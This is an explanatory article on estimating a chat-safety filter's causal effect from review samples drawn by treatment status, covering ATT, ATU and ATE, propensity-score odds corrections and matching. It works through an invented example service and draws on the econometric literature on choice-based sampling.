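# Estimating a safety intervention's effect from logs sampled by treatment status

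## The effects to be estimated and the way safety logs are drawn

Developers of AI chat services try to make harmful replies rarer by installing filters that intervene when a conversation looks dangerous, or by training the model further so that it answers differently. To learn how well such a safety intervention works in use, developers and outside auditors examine deployment logs, the stored conversations between the system and its users. Reviewers cannot grade millions of conversations by hand, so they grade a sample, which often contains a much higher proportion of conversations on which the intervention acted than ordinary traffic does.

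Analysts can still use a sample drawn by treatment status to estimate the intervention's effect on the conversations it reached. But their estimate of the average effect over all traffic will be wrong unless they correct for how reviewers drew the sample. Both results come from econometrics, where researchers had the same problem with surveys of commuters and later with evaluations of job training.

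### Filters and new models

A filter acts on single conversations. The treatment, D, is 1 if the filter acted on the conversation and 0 if it let the conversation pass. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the reply that reached the user was harmful and 0 if it was not.

Training changes the model for every conversation it handles, so the untreated conversations have to come from a model without that training. Companies commonly release a new model in stages, running it alongside the old one for a while, and a conversation then counts as treated if the new model serves it. A filter selects conversations by their content, whereas a staged release can assign them at random or start with paying customers or one country. If it starts with a particular group, the treated conversations may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

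### Potential outcomes and three averages

Each conversation has two potential outcomes, Y₁ if the intervention acts and Y₀ if it does not. The effect on that conversation is Y₁ − Y₀. The log records only one of these outcomes because a conversation cannot be both treated and untreated. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) therefore compare estimating causal effects to a missing data problem. They also assume that one unit's outcome does not depend on how another unit was treated. This assumption can fail in chat logs because a user whose request triggers the filter may rephrase it in a second conversation.

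Effects on single conversations are out of reach, but averages are not. Three of them matter here, with E standing for the mean over the service's traffic:

- the average treatment effect, ATE = E(Y₁ − Y₀), taken over all conversations;
- the effect on the treated, ATT = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1), taken over those the intervention reached;
- the effect on the untreated, ATU = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 0), taken over those it did not reach.

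If p is the treated share of all traffic, then ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

Someone who wants to know how many harmful replies a filter has prevented so far needs the ATT, while someone deciding whether to extend the filter to conversations it now lets pass needs the ATU. The ATE compares a service in which every conversation is treated with one in which none is. It is the natural choice for a new model, because the company intends to move everybody to it eventually. It is nearly meaningless for a filter that refuses to answer, because nobody plans to refuse all traffic, but it makes sense for a filter that has the reply rewritten under stricter instructions, because a company could in principle do that every time.

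### An invented service

The chat service in this example is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented or calculated from invented ones. It handles 1,000,000 conversations, each either low-risk or high-risk depending on what the user asks. The filter acts on a random 1% of the low-risk conversations and a random 16% of the high-risk ones.

| Illustration: all traffic | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
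|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Treated | 8,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Untreated | 792,000 | 168,000 | 960,000 |
| Harmful replies if untreated | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Harmful replies if treated | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Effect, in percentage points | −0.5 | −8 | −2.0 |

The treated share p is 4%. High-risk conversations make up 80% of the treated group, so the ATT is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−8) = −6.5 percentage points, or 2,600 harmful replies prevented across 40,000 treated conversations. Only 17.5% of untreated conversations are high-risk, so the ATU is 0.825 × (−0.5) + 0.175 × (−8), or about −1.81 points. The ATE, shown in the last column of the table, is the weighted sum of these two effects, 0.04 × (−6.5) + 0.96 × (−1.81), or about −2.0 points.

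An analyst can't see any of this directly, even with the full log. The log does show how many conversations in each group ended in a harmful reply: 680 of the 40,000 treated conversations (1.7%) and 24,720 of the 960,000 untreated ones (2.575%). The raw gap is −0.875 percentage points, less than half the ATE and about a seventh of the ATT.

The filter looks weak because it was applied mostly to riskier conversations. Without it, the treated group would have had a harm rate of 8.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%), more than three times the comparison group's 2.575%. The filter reduced the treated group's rate to 1.7%, a drop of 6.5 percentage points, but the raw comparison starts from 2.575% and shows a drop of only 0.875 points. If the filter had been somewhat weaker, the raw gap would have changed sign, and the filter would have appeared to cause harm even though it prevented it. This is confounding,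 which occurs when something that affects the outcome, here the risk level, also affects who gets treated.

### What a fair comparison needs

The usual remedy is to compare treated and untreated conversations that have the same covariates X, meaning what is known about a conversation before the intervention acts. In the example, X is just the risk level. If the intervention is a new model, everything in the reply comes after the treatment and cannot serve as a covariate, so the analyst has to judge risk from the user's message or the account. If the intervention is an output filter, the analyst can also use the draft that the filter inspected, but not the reply that the user finally received.

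Rosenbaum and Rubin define the propensity score as the probability of treatment given the covariates, e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x). In the invented service, it is 0.01 for low-risk conversations and 0.16 for high-risk ones. When there are many covariates, few conversations match exactly on all of them. Much of the score's appeal is that conversations can be matched on this one number instead, because treated and untreated conversations with the same score have the same distribution of the observed covariates.

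Two conditions make the comparison valid. Unconfoundedness requires that, among conversations with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Overlap requires that 0 < e(x) < 1, so that at every covariate value a conversation could be either treated or untreated. If both hold, the analyst can take the difference in mean outcomes between treated and untreated conversations at each value of X and average these differences over the distribution of X in all traffic. In the example, this gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.0, the true ATE.

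The invented filter meets both conditions because it acts at random within each risk level. A real filter that reads the text may react to wording that the recorded risk level doesn't capture, and then unconfoundedness fails. A filter that always acts above a fixed score leaves no untreated conversations above that score, so overlap fails if the score is among the covariates. Randomly assigning conversations to an old or a new model meets both conditions by design. It also makes the three averages equal except for chance differences, because the treated conversations are then a random sample of the traffic.

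Rosenbaum and Rubin also assume that the units under study are a simple random sample from the population, so the distribution of X in the data can represent its distribution in all traffic. Safety reviewers have good reasons not to draw such a sample.

### Why reviewers oversample

Treated conversations can be very rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested a filter built by Anthropic on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from its Claude.ai service. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report an even lower rate for a successor, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system runs on live traffic without acting on it. At that rate, a reviewer would need a simple random sample of about eight million exchanges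 to get 4,000 flagged ones.

Harm is rare too, and grading is expensive. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, tracks what fraction of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that uniform random samples can contain too few violations for a stable daily figure. Their system therefore gives content with many views and a high risk score a better chance of selection, and afterwards weights each item by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. They have also handed the labelling to a language model, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review by their account, and they still ration labels in this way. So cheaper grading has not removed the motive. (Pinterest samples by exposure and risk score, which is a different matter from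 sampling by treatment and has different consequences.)

The invented service treats 4% of conversations, a larger share than these systems do. Even so, a simple random sample of 8,000 would contain about 320 treated conversations, and only about five of those would have ended in a harmful reply. A harm rate for the treated group based on so few cases is hardly worth reporting.

### Commuters and trainees

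Transport researchers had run into the problem by the 1970s. The standard treatment is Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977). A researcher studying how people travel to work can draw households at random and ask each commuter which mode they use, but it is often cheaper to question rail and bus passengers at the station and drivers at the car park. This method samples people by the choice they made, so the proportions of passengers and drivers in the data depend on where the interviewers stood. Manski and Lerman called this choice-based sampling. They expected it to be cost-effective wherever people gather according to what they have chosen, as pupils do in schools and patients in hospitals, and they showed that a researcher can still estimate a model of the choice from such data.

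Researchers first used choice-based sampling to reduce costs, and soon also to study rare outcomes. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, notes that sampling at rates that depend on the choice can provide enough observations of each outcome, and that weighting then recovers the population figures. Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, gives rare diseases as an example and compares the design to medical case-control studies, which sample people with a disease and people without it. He also observes that the early work, including Manski and Lerman's, assumed that the researcher knows exactly how common each choice is in the population.

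Manski and Lerman wanted to explain the choice itself, whereas programme evaluation treats the choice as the treatment and estimates its effect. This change came from studies of American job-training schemes. Few people enrol in such a scheme, so evaluators gathered data on as many trainees as they could and added a comparison group. Song and Yu (2018), in *Treatment Effects for Which Population?*, report that trainees typically made up about 50% of the study sample and around 3% of the population. A safety log is similar when filtered conversations make up half of the log but only 4% of the service's conversations.

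Evaluators of training programmes often do not know what share of the population was treated, as Heckman and Todd (2009) point out in *A Note on Adapting Propensity Score Matching and Selection Models*. Their example is the National Supported Work programme, which served former convicts, drug addicts and welfare recipients. Few data sets record enough to establish whether a person was eligible for it, so the size of the eligible population is uncertain. A company that logs every action of its chat filter can calculate the treated share exactly, but an outside auditor who receives only the sampled conversations would need the company to supply that figure.

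### The sample

Song and Yu define treatment-based sampling as drawing a predetermined number of cases at random within each treatment group. Their definition also allows finer groups, such as trainees in one region, and they call the sampling "pure" when treatment alone defines the groups. For the invented service, suppose that reviewers draw 4,000 of the 40,000 treated conversations and 4,000 of the 960,000 untreated ones. A treated conversation has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the sample, and an untreated one has a 1 in 240 chance. The treated share is 50% in the sample (q), compared with 4% among all conversations (p).

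Because the draw within each group is random, each group keeps its own mix of risk levels. The counts below are expected values, and an actual draw would differ slightly.

| Illustration: the drawn sample | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| of which harmful | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Untreated | 3,300 | 700 | 4,000 |
| of which harmful | 33 | 70 | 103 |

The reviewers now have 68 harmful replies in the treated group, where a simple random sample of the same size would have given them five. But the sampling also changes the mix of conversations. High-risk conversations are 20% of traffic but nearly half of the sample (3,900 of 8,000). The propensity score changes too. In the sample, 19.5% of low-risk conversations (800 of 4,100) and 82% of high-risk ones (3,200 of 3,900) are treated, compared with 1% and 16% in all traffic. Song and Yu therefore distinguish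 the propensity score in the target population from the one in the distribution that the sampling design creates. An analyst who fits a propensity model to the sample without weights estimates the second.

### Confounding and sampling

Two separate processes have now shaped the data. The filter settled which conversations were treated, and the reviewers settled which conversations anyone would read. Either can lead an estimate astray without the other. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, make the separation exact by splitting the error of a simple comparison of means into two terms:

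ATE in the population − raw gap = (ATE in the population − ATE in the sample) + (ATE in the sample − raw gap)

The first bracket is error from sample selection. The second is error from treatment imbalance, meaning differences between the treated and untreated cases in the sample.

They illustrate this with two studies of breast cancer surgery. In one, a trial, the US National Institutes of Health randomly assigned 237 women to either mastectomy or an operation that conserves the breast. Random assignment made imbalance between the two groups a small worry, but the women had all agreed to take part and were able to travel for follow-up visits, so they may differ from patients in general. The other study used records of 5,000 patients from five states and four metropolitan areas. These patients were much closer to patients at large, but doctors had chosen each woman's operation, presumably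 with her condition in mind, so the groups may have been imbalanced. Random assignment deals with the imbalance and random sampling deals with the selection, so using one does not remove the need for the other.

The safety sample has both errors. Its raw gap is 1.7% − 2.575% = −0.875 points, the same as in the full log, because sampling by treatment status doesn't change the confounding between the two groups. A larger sample drawn in the same way would not help. The average effect over the 8,000 sampled conversations is about −4.16 points, because high-risk conversations, where the filter has its largest effect, are so common among them. The sampling error is therefore −2.0 − (−4.16), or about +2.16 points, and the imbalance error is −4.16 − (−0.875), or about −3.28 points. The two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the raw gap is 1.125 points smaller in magnitude than the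 true ATE.

The two biases cancel here only by coincidence, but because they do, correcting just one can make the estimate worse. If an analyst sees that the filter favours risky conversations, compares treated and untreated conversations within each risk level, and then averages over the sample as it stands, she removes the confounding completely. Yet her estimate is −4.16 points, which is further from the true effect of −2.0 than the raw gap with both biases. If she instead restores every group to its true share of the traffic and compares the plain means, she removes the sampling bias but not the confounding, and again gets −0.875.

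The two corrections also require different knowledge. To correct for the sampling, the analyst needs the rates at which the reviewers drew from each group, which a company can look up. To correct for the confounding, she needs covariates that account for every link between the filter's action and the harm that would have occurred without it. The risk level does this by construction in the invented service, but with a real log she has to argue that her covariates do.

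## Why the average effect is biased and the effect on the treated is not

Reviewers draw at random within each treatment group, so the treated and untreated halves of the sample each resemble the traffic they were drawn from. The sample differs from overall traffic only in the proportion that is treated, which affects the ATE but not the ATT.

### What the draw preserves

*Stratifying on Treatment Status* (Hahn, Ham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that sampling at random within each treatment group keeps the joint distribution of Y and X in that group the same as in the population. In the invented service, the harm rate among high-risk conversations is 2% for treated ones and 10% for untreated ones, in both the traffic and the sample. Each group's mix of risk levels also stays the same, however many of its conversations the reviewers read.

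If unconfoundedness holds in the traffic, it also holds in the sample, because the reviewers drew the sample based only on D. The difference between treated and untreated harm rates at each risk level is therefore still the filter's effect, −0.5 points at low risk and −8 points at high risk.

Anything that pools the two groups does change. Write f(x | D = 1) and f(x | D = 0) for the distribution of the covariates among treated and untreated conversations. The distribution over both groups together is then

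- in all traffic: p × f(x | D = 1) + (1 − p) × f(x | D = 0)
- in the sample: q × f(x | D = 1) + (1 − q) × f(x | D = 0)

This is why high-risk conversations make up 20% of the traffic (0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 17.5%) but 48.75% of the sample (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 17.5%). The propensity score and the overall harm rate shift for the same reason. The harm rate falls from 2.54% in the traffic to 2.14% in the sample, despite the larger share of high-risk conversations, because the filter acted on half of the sample but only 4% of the traffic.

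### The effect on the treated

The ATT is the difference between two means over the treated group:

ATT = E(Y₁ | D = 1) − E(Y₀ | D = 1)

The log supplies the first mean directly, because Y₁ is what happened to these conversations. It can't supply the second, the harm rate they would have had without the filter. Unconfoundedness fills the gap. At any covariate value x, treated conversations would have had the same harm rate without the filter as the untreated conversations did have, so E(Y₀ | D = 1, X = x) = E(Y | D = 0, X = x). Averaging this over the covariates of the treated group gives

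ATT = E(Y | D = 1) − E[ E(Y | D = 0, X) | D = 1 ]

The sample holds every piece of this expression:

- E(Y | D = 1) is the harm rate of the treated group, 68 in 4,000, or 1.7%.
- E(Y | D = 0, X) is the harm rate of untreated conversations at each risk level, 33 in 3,300 (1%) at low risk and 70 in 700 (10%) at high risk.
- The outer mean weights those two rates by the treated group's own mix, 800 low-risk conversations to 3,200 high-risk ones, which gives 8.2%.

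The result is 1.7% − 8.2% = −6.5 points, which equals the true ATT. Each term in this calculation is a mean or a mix within one treatment group, so the calculation uses neither p nor q. If the reviewers had drawn 6,000 treated and 2,000 untreated conversations, these rates and mixes would have the same expected values. Heckman and Todd explain more generally that matching is robust to choice-based sampling because it is defined conditional on treatment status.

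Estimating the ATT requires weaker conditions than the two in the previous section. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, point out that only Y₀ has to be unrelated to treatment given the covariates, and that e(x) has to be below 1 but may be 0. If a filter never acts on requests for cooking recipes, the ATT can still be estimated, because there are no treated recipe requests that need a comparison. If a filter rewrites replies only where it can produce a safe rewrite, treatment is related to Y₁. The ATT can still be estimated as long as the ease of rewriting is unrelated to whether the original reply was harmful.

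Reviewers sometimes choose the untreated conversations by matching instead of drawing them at random. They match each treated conversation to an untreated one at the same risk level, which gives 800 low-risk and 3,200 high-risk untreated conversations. About 328 of these 4,000 (8.2%) would have ended in a harmful reply, and the unadjusted difference between the groups is −6.5 points. An appendix to *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison* (2025) proves that sampling all the exposed cases and matching unexposed ones to them yields the ATT, and that starting from the unexposed yields the ATU. A matched comparison group no longer shows the mix of risk levels in untreated traffic, so the analyst can't estimate the ATU or the ATE without getting that mix from another source.

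### The average effect

The ATU has a formula that mirrors the one for the ATT:

ATU = E[ E(Y | D = 1, X) | D = 0 ] − E(Y | D = 0)

For the ATU, the analyst weights the treated harm rates, 0.5% and 2%, by the untreated group's mix of 82.5% low-risk and 17.5% high-risk conversations. This gives 0.7625%, the harm rate that untreated conversations would have had with the filter. Their actual rate was 2.575%, so the ATU is −1.8125 percentage points, and this calculation doesn't use p either.

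It enters only when the analyst combines the two effects into the ATE:

ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU

Song and Yu (2017), in *Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling Designs*, write the ATE in this way to show how it depends on the groups' population shares. An analyst who adjusts for X but averages over the sample as it stands has the right group effects and weights them by q and 1 − q instead:

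unweighted estimate = q × ATT + (1 − q) × ATU

Subtracting the true ATE from this leaves the bias:

bias = (q − p) × (ATT − ATU)

For the invented service, the bias is (0.50 − 0.04) × (−6.5 + 1.8125), or about −2.16 points, which is the full difference between the true effect of −2.0 and the −4.16 found earlier. Calculating by risk level gives the same figure. The effects of −0.5 and −8 points are correct, but the analyst weights them by 51.25% and 48.75% instead of by their shares of the traffic, 80% and 20%. Hahn and colleagues describe this error as averaging the conditional effects over the wrong distribution of X. They also show that conditioning on the propensity score, or weighting by its inverse, does not remove the error as long as the final average is over the sample.

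The reviewers' choice of q moves the unweighted estimate, although nothing about the filter or the traffic has changed:

| Illustration: treated share of the sample (q) | ATT | ATU | Unweighted average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (equal to p) | −6.5 | −1.81 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 25% | −6.5 | −1.81 | −2.98 | −0.98 |
| 50% | −6.5 | −1.81 | −4.16 | −2.16 |
| 75% | −6.5 | −1.81 | −5.33 | −3.33 |

Two audit teams could therefore study the same filter in the same month, adjust correctly for risk, and publish average effects more than two points apart because one team read more filtered conversations than the other.

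The bias exaggerates the benefit here because the filter helps more in the conversations where it acts than it would in the others. If an intervention were poorly targeted, so that it would help the untreated conversations more, oversampling the treated ones would make it look weaker than it is. If the effects on the two groups had opposite signs, the unweighted average could have the wrong sign.

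Matching with propensity scores fitted to choice-based samples can identify the effect at each covariate value and the ATT, but not the ATE. Heckman and Todd conclude that it can identify "population treatment effects", a phrase Hahn and colleagues urge care with. Song and Yu credit Heckman and Todd with a result about the effect on the treated, which is the safer reading. Readers of the older literature might not expect the ATE to be biased. Hahn and colleagues note that earlier work on parametric models found bias from stratifying on endogenous variables but typically none from stratifying on exogenous ones, and a treatment that is unconfounded given X seems exogenous.

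### When the bias disappears

The bias is a product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The factor q − p is zero when the sample has the same treated share as the traffic, as a simple random sample does on average. Reviewers who oversample one group deliberately make the two shares differ.

The factor ATT − ATU is zero when the intervention works equally well in both groups. It helps to write the gap in terms of the propensity score e(X) and the effect at each covariate value, τ(X):

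ATT − ATU = Cov( e(X), τ(X) ) / ( p × (1 − p) )

Cov is the covariance over all traffic. The two group effects differ only if a conversation's chance of receiving treatment is correlated with how much the treatment affects it. A filter's effects can vary widely across conversations without causing this difference, as long as the filter selects conversations independently of those effects.

*Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling* (Song and Yu, 2020), another version of the same paper, supports this with a simulation of a training programme in which the enrolled share of the population varied from 1% to 50%. When effects varied between people but enrolment did not depend on the relevant covariates, the ATE stayed at about 2.99 in one of its two set-ups. When enrolment depended on the covariates but effects did not, the ATE stayed at about 2.00. When both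 depended on the same covariates, the ATE fell from 4.13 to 3.36 as enrolment rose, because this programme mostly enrolled the people who gained least.

The bias can be small in real programmes. Song and Yu also estimated the effect of training under the US Job Training Partnership Act on the earnings of 5,732 adult women over 30 months. They did not know what share of eligible women had taken part, so they tried several values. The estimated ATE was $1,888 for a share of 5% and $1,862.50 for a share of 90%, with standard errors of around $350. Since the ATE is linear in p, this implies an ATT of about $1,860 and an ATU of about $1,890. An analyst who ignored the sampling would have been wrong by less than $30. The bias is much less likely to be this small for a safety filter, because its developers build it to act on the conversations where harm is probable, and those are the conversations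 with the most harm to prevent.

Randomising the rollout removes the gap because it makes the three averages equal apart from chance. Reviewers can then read 4,000 conversations from each model, new and old, and compare the unadjusted harm rates. Hahn and colleagues note that stratifying on D poses no problem under random assignment, because no averaging over X is needed.

The exception requires the same assignment rate for everybody. The invented filter also acts at random within each risk level, but at rates of 1% and 16%, and its unweighted estimate is off by more than two points. A company that randomises a new model to 50% of its free users and 5% of its paying customers has the same problem if the model's effect differs between the two groups. The exception also requires reviewers to sample only by arm. If they read extra conversations from one arm because a classifier marked them as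 risky, the two samples no longer have the same mix of conversations.

Microsoft released one Windows feature by random assignment and by opt-in at the same time, and Young and Dillon compared the results. The company switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of the devices in an experiment, while 4.5% of the devices in a similar group had it because their users had opted in. Oversampling the treated devices in the experiment would not bias the average effect. In the opt-in group, the bias would depend on the outcome. Users who opted in used their devices more, and Young and Dillon found that the feature reduced its targeted outcome further on heavily used devices, so the covariance is probably not zero. For a second, general measure of performance, they found no meaningful variation in the effect. Oversampling the treated opt-in devices would therefore distort the average effect on the targeted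 outcome but barely change the average effect on the general one. An auditor who grades replies for both harm and needless refusal should check the gap between ATT and ATU separately for each.

### Matching the effect to the question

An analyst has to settle which effect she wants before any of this matters. *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* makes that choice the first step of the analysis (2020). Young and Dillon regard the ATT as the most relevant effect for policy if the treated cases are representative of all that are ever likely to be treated. For the invented filter, the three effects translate into very different numbers of harmful replies:

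| Illustration: the question | Effect | Harmful replies averted |
|---|---|---|
| What has the filter achieved so far, or what would switching it off cost? | ATT | 40,000 × 6.5% = 2,600 |
| What would be gained by extending it to the conversations it now lets pass? | ATU | 960,000 × 1.8125% = 17,400 |
| How would filtering everything compare with filtering nothing? | ATE | 1,000,000 × 2.0% = 20,000 |

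Using the effect from the wrong row can produce large errors. A manager who knows that the filter cuts harm by 6.5 points where it acts might expect it to avert 62,400 harmful replies in the 960,000 remaining conversations, more than three times the true figure. The unweighted average, −4.16 points, gives an even worse estimate. Applied to all traffic, it would mean about 41,600 harmful replies averted, but the service would produce only 28,000 without the filter.

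The figure of −4.16 is correct only for the conversations that the reviewers read. The tutorial on covariate balancing, which compares two treatment programmes for adolescents who use drugs, describes its ATE as the effect for all adolescents "in our sample". The distinction between sample and population matters little when researchers draw the sample at random, but when they set the treated share themselves, the average effect over the sample applies to a mix of treated and untreated cases that exists only in that sample.

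Many decisions don't match any row of the table. For example, the company might lower the filter's threshold so that it catches every high-risk conversation and leaves the low-risk ones alone. It would then treat another 168,000 conversations with an effect of −8 points each and prevent 13,440 harmful replies, which is most of what a full extension could achieve. None of the three averages gives this number. The analyst calculates it by multiplying the effect at high risk, which the sampling preserves, by the number of untreated high-risk conversations.

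Estimating the effect of extending the filter to untreated conversations also requires stronger assumptions than estimating its effect on those it has already treated. The ATU estimate uses harm rates from treated conversations, so the log must include treated conversations at every covariate value that occurs among the untreated. Recipe requests did not interfere with estimating the ATT, but if the filter has never acted on one, they are an obstacle to estimating the ATU because the log contains no evidence of what the filter would do to them.

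### What the sample reveals without the treated share

Song and Yu tabulate what remains knowable when the analyst does not have the treated share, as may happen to an outside auditor. They call an effect identified if unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down to a single value, and set-identified if such data would only narrow it to a range. For sampling by treatment alone, under unconfoundedness and overlap, their results are:

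| Treated share of the population (p) | ATE | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Identified | Identified |
| Unknown | Set-identified | Identified |

Their table omits the ATU, which behaves like the ATT because its formula does not contain p either. The table also includes samples drawn by treatment and another characteristic together, where even the ATT can depend on population shares. In the invented service, an auditor who knew nothing about p could conclude only that the ATE lies between −6.5 and −1.81 points. The exception is again a uniformly randomised rollout, where the auditor does not need p.

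From the sample, the auditor can establish the ATT, a 6.5-point reduction in harm in the conversations the filter acts on, but not how many harmful replies the filter averted. To calculate that it averted 2,600, she also has to know that it acted on 40,000 conversations. She can't get that number from the sample, because the reviewers chose how many of those conversations to include. If the company discloses it along with the total volume of traffic, she can calculate p and estimate the ATE from the same 8,000 conversations.

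## Reweighting the sample

With two risk levels, an analyst can calculate all three effects by hand from the eight counts in the drawn sample. Real logs record many more covariates, such as language, topic, account age and the scores of other classifiers, so analysts use the propensity score instead. A model fitted to the drawn sample gives the wrong propensity scores, but the odds computed from them differ from the correct odds only by a constant factor. An analyst can estimate the ATT without knowing this factor, and can calculate it from p and q to estimate the ATE.

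### From true odds to sample odds

The odds of treatment are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Write e(x) for the propensity score in all traffic and s(x) for the score in the sample. By Bayes' rule, the covariates of the two treatment groups have the distributions

- f(x | D = 1) = e(x) × f(x) / p
- f(x | D = 0) = (1 − e(x)) × f(x) / (1 − p)

where f(x) is the distribution over all traffic. A share q of the sample comes from the treated distribution and a share 1 − q from the untreated one. At covariate value x, the odds that a sampled conversation is a treated one are therefore

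s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = [q × f(x | D = 1)] / [(1 − q) × f(x | D = 0)]

Substituting the two expressions from Bayes' rule makes f(x) cancel, which leaves the relation that Heckman and Todd derive:

sample odds = true odds × [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p]

In the invented service, the factor is (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.96 / 0.04) = 24 for both risk levels.

| Illustration: chance of treatment | Low-risk | High-risk |
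|---|---|---|
| True propensity | 1% | 16% |
| True odds | 0.0101 | 0.1905 |
| Sample odds (true odds × 24) | 0.2424 | 4.571 |
| Sample propensity | 19.5% | 82.1% |

The sampling rates give the same number, 24. Reviewers kept 1 in 10 treated conversations and 1 in 240 untreated ones, so at any risk level the ratio of treated to untreated conversations is 24 times as high in the sample as in the traffic.

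An evaluator who does not know p can still learn the true odds up to an unknown multiplier. The easier way is to fit an ordinary model of treatment to the sample, as if it had been drawn at random, and convert the model's predictions to odds. She could also estimate the covariate distributions of the two groups and divide one by the other, but this takes a lot of data when there are many covariates.

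A logit model suits this because it makes the logarithm of the odds a linear function of the covariates. Multiplying the odds by 24 adds ln 24, or about 3.18, to the intercept and leaves the slopes unchanged. In the example, the intercept moves from −4.60 in the traffic to −1.42 in the sample, while the coefficient on high risk stays at 2.94. Epidemiologists rely on the same property when they fit a logistic regression to a case-control study and estimate odds ratios without correcting for how they chose the cases. Kennedy, Sjölander and Small (2015), in *Semiparametric causal inference in matched cohort studies*, start from that practice and establish a similar result for effects on the treated.

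Other models do not adjust to the sampling as well. *Testing for Average Treatment Effects in Choice-Based Samples* (Akashi and Horie, 2024) uses a probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, and gives it a slope but no intercept. In one of the paper's simulations, 5% of the population but about half of the sample was treated, and the treatment had no average effect at any covariate value. Weighting by the inverse of the uncorrected propensities produced an average estimate of about 0.14. With around 800 treated cases, a test that should have falsely detected an effect in 5% of the runs did so in 77%. The probit had no intercept to adjust for the extra treated cases, so it fitted the sample badly and left confounding in the estimate. Averaging over the wrong mix of people cannot explain the error, because the average effect was zero at every covariate value.

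The odds relation holds for any method, including machine learning, that estimates the sample propensity correctly. Many analysts, however, rebalance the two classes before training a classifier. The q in the formula is then the treated share of the rebalanced training data, so the factor is no longer 24.

### Weighting the untreated by their odds

For the ATT, the untreated conversations have to stand in for the treated ones, but too few of them are high-risk. Dividing one of the Bayes expressions by the other shows how to correct the mix:

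f(x | D = 1) = f(x | D = 0) × true odds(x) × (1 − p) / p

If each untreated conversation counts in proportion to its odds of treatment, the untreated group takes on the treated group's mix of covariates. The part of the expression that depends on p is the same for every conversation. It disappears when the analyst normalises, which means dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights:

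estimated E(Y₀ | D = 1) = Σ odds(Xᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ odds(Xᵢ), summing over the untreated

Sample odds equal the true odds times a constant that cancels, so both give the same answer. Song and Yu use this cancellation to write the ATT entirely in terms of the sampling distribution.

| Illustration: untreated half of the sample | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,300 | 700 | 4,000 |
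| Weight of each (sample odds) | 0.2424 | 4.571 | |
| Weighted conversations | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Weighted harmful replies | 8 | 320 | 328 |

The weighted harm rate is 328 in 4,000, or 8.2%. The treated group's actual rate is 1.7%, so the estimated ATT is −6.5 percentage points, as before. With true odds, the weighted counts would be about 33 and 133 instead of 800 and 3,200, but the 20:80 mix and the 8.2% rate would be the same.

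Normalising matters because of that difference in scale. An analyst who used true odds and divided by the 4,000 treated conversations would get a harm rate of 0.34% without the filter and conclude that the filter had raised the harm rate by 1.36 percentage points.

To estimate the ATU, the analyst instead weights treated conversations by the inverse of their odds of treatment. The 800 low-risk and 3,200 high-risk treated conversations then have weighted counts of 3,300 and 700, and the estimate is again −1.8125 points.

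Song and Yu also give a version that needs no parametric model. For each untreated case, they count the treated and untreated cases with similar covariates, giving closer ones more weight, and use the ratio of the two counts as the odds. With two risk levels, this amounts to dividing 800 by 3,300 and 3,200 by 700.

Whichever model supplies the odds, the analyst should compare the treated group's covariate means with the untreated group's weighted means. If the means still differ, the propensity model is wrong or the groups barely overlap. This check does not require p either.

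### Matching on the log odds

An analyst can match conversations by propensity score instead of weighting them. When p is unknown, Heckman and Todd recommend matching on the log odds. The sampling adds 3.18 to every conversation's log odds, so the distances between conversations don't change, and each conversation's nearest neighbour on the sample log odds is also its nearest neighbour on the true log odds.

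They go further and say that matching on the log odds gives the same estimates as matching on the true propensity score, because the odds preserve the ranking of the neighbours. This is not quite right. The odds preserve the order of the scores, but the choice of neighbour depends on the distances between them. Suppose the company replaced its two risk levels with a finer scale, with the factor still at 24, and the analyst had two candidates, at 10% and 24%, to match with a treated conversation whose true propensity is 16%.

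| Illustration: distance to the treated conversation | Candidate at 10% | Candidate at 24% | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True propensity, in points | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10% |
| Sample propensity, in points | 9.3 | 6.3 | 24% |
| Log odds, in traffic or sample | 0.54 | 0.51 | 24% |

With matching on the raw scores, the chosen neighbour depends on the sampling. Matching on the log odds gives the same neighbour however many treated conversations the reviewers read, although this neighbour differs from the one chosen on the true propensity. None of these distances is uniquely correct. The differences between the matches disappear when exact matches are available, as in the two-level example, and shrink as the pool of untreated conversations grows denser.

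Using a caliper, the maximum distance allowed for a match, makes the problem worse. Conversations with true propensities of 1% and 4% are 3 points apart in the traffic but 30 points apart in the sample (19.5% and 50%). With a caliper of 5 points, the analyst could match them on the true scores but not on the sample scores. Propensities of 50% and 70% become 96% and 98.2% in the sample, so the same caliper would allow a match that the true scores rule out. Kernel matching, which gives nearer neighbours more weight, is also sensitive to these changes in distance.

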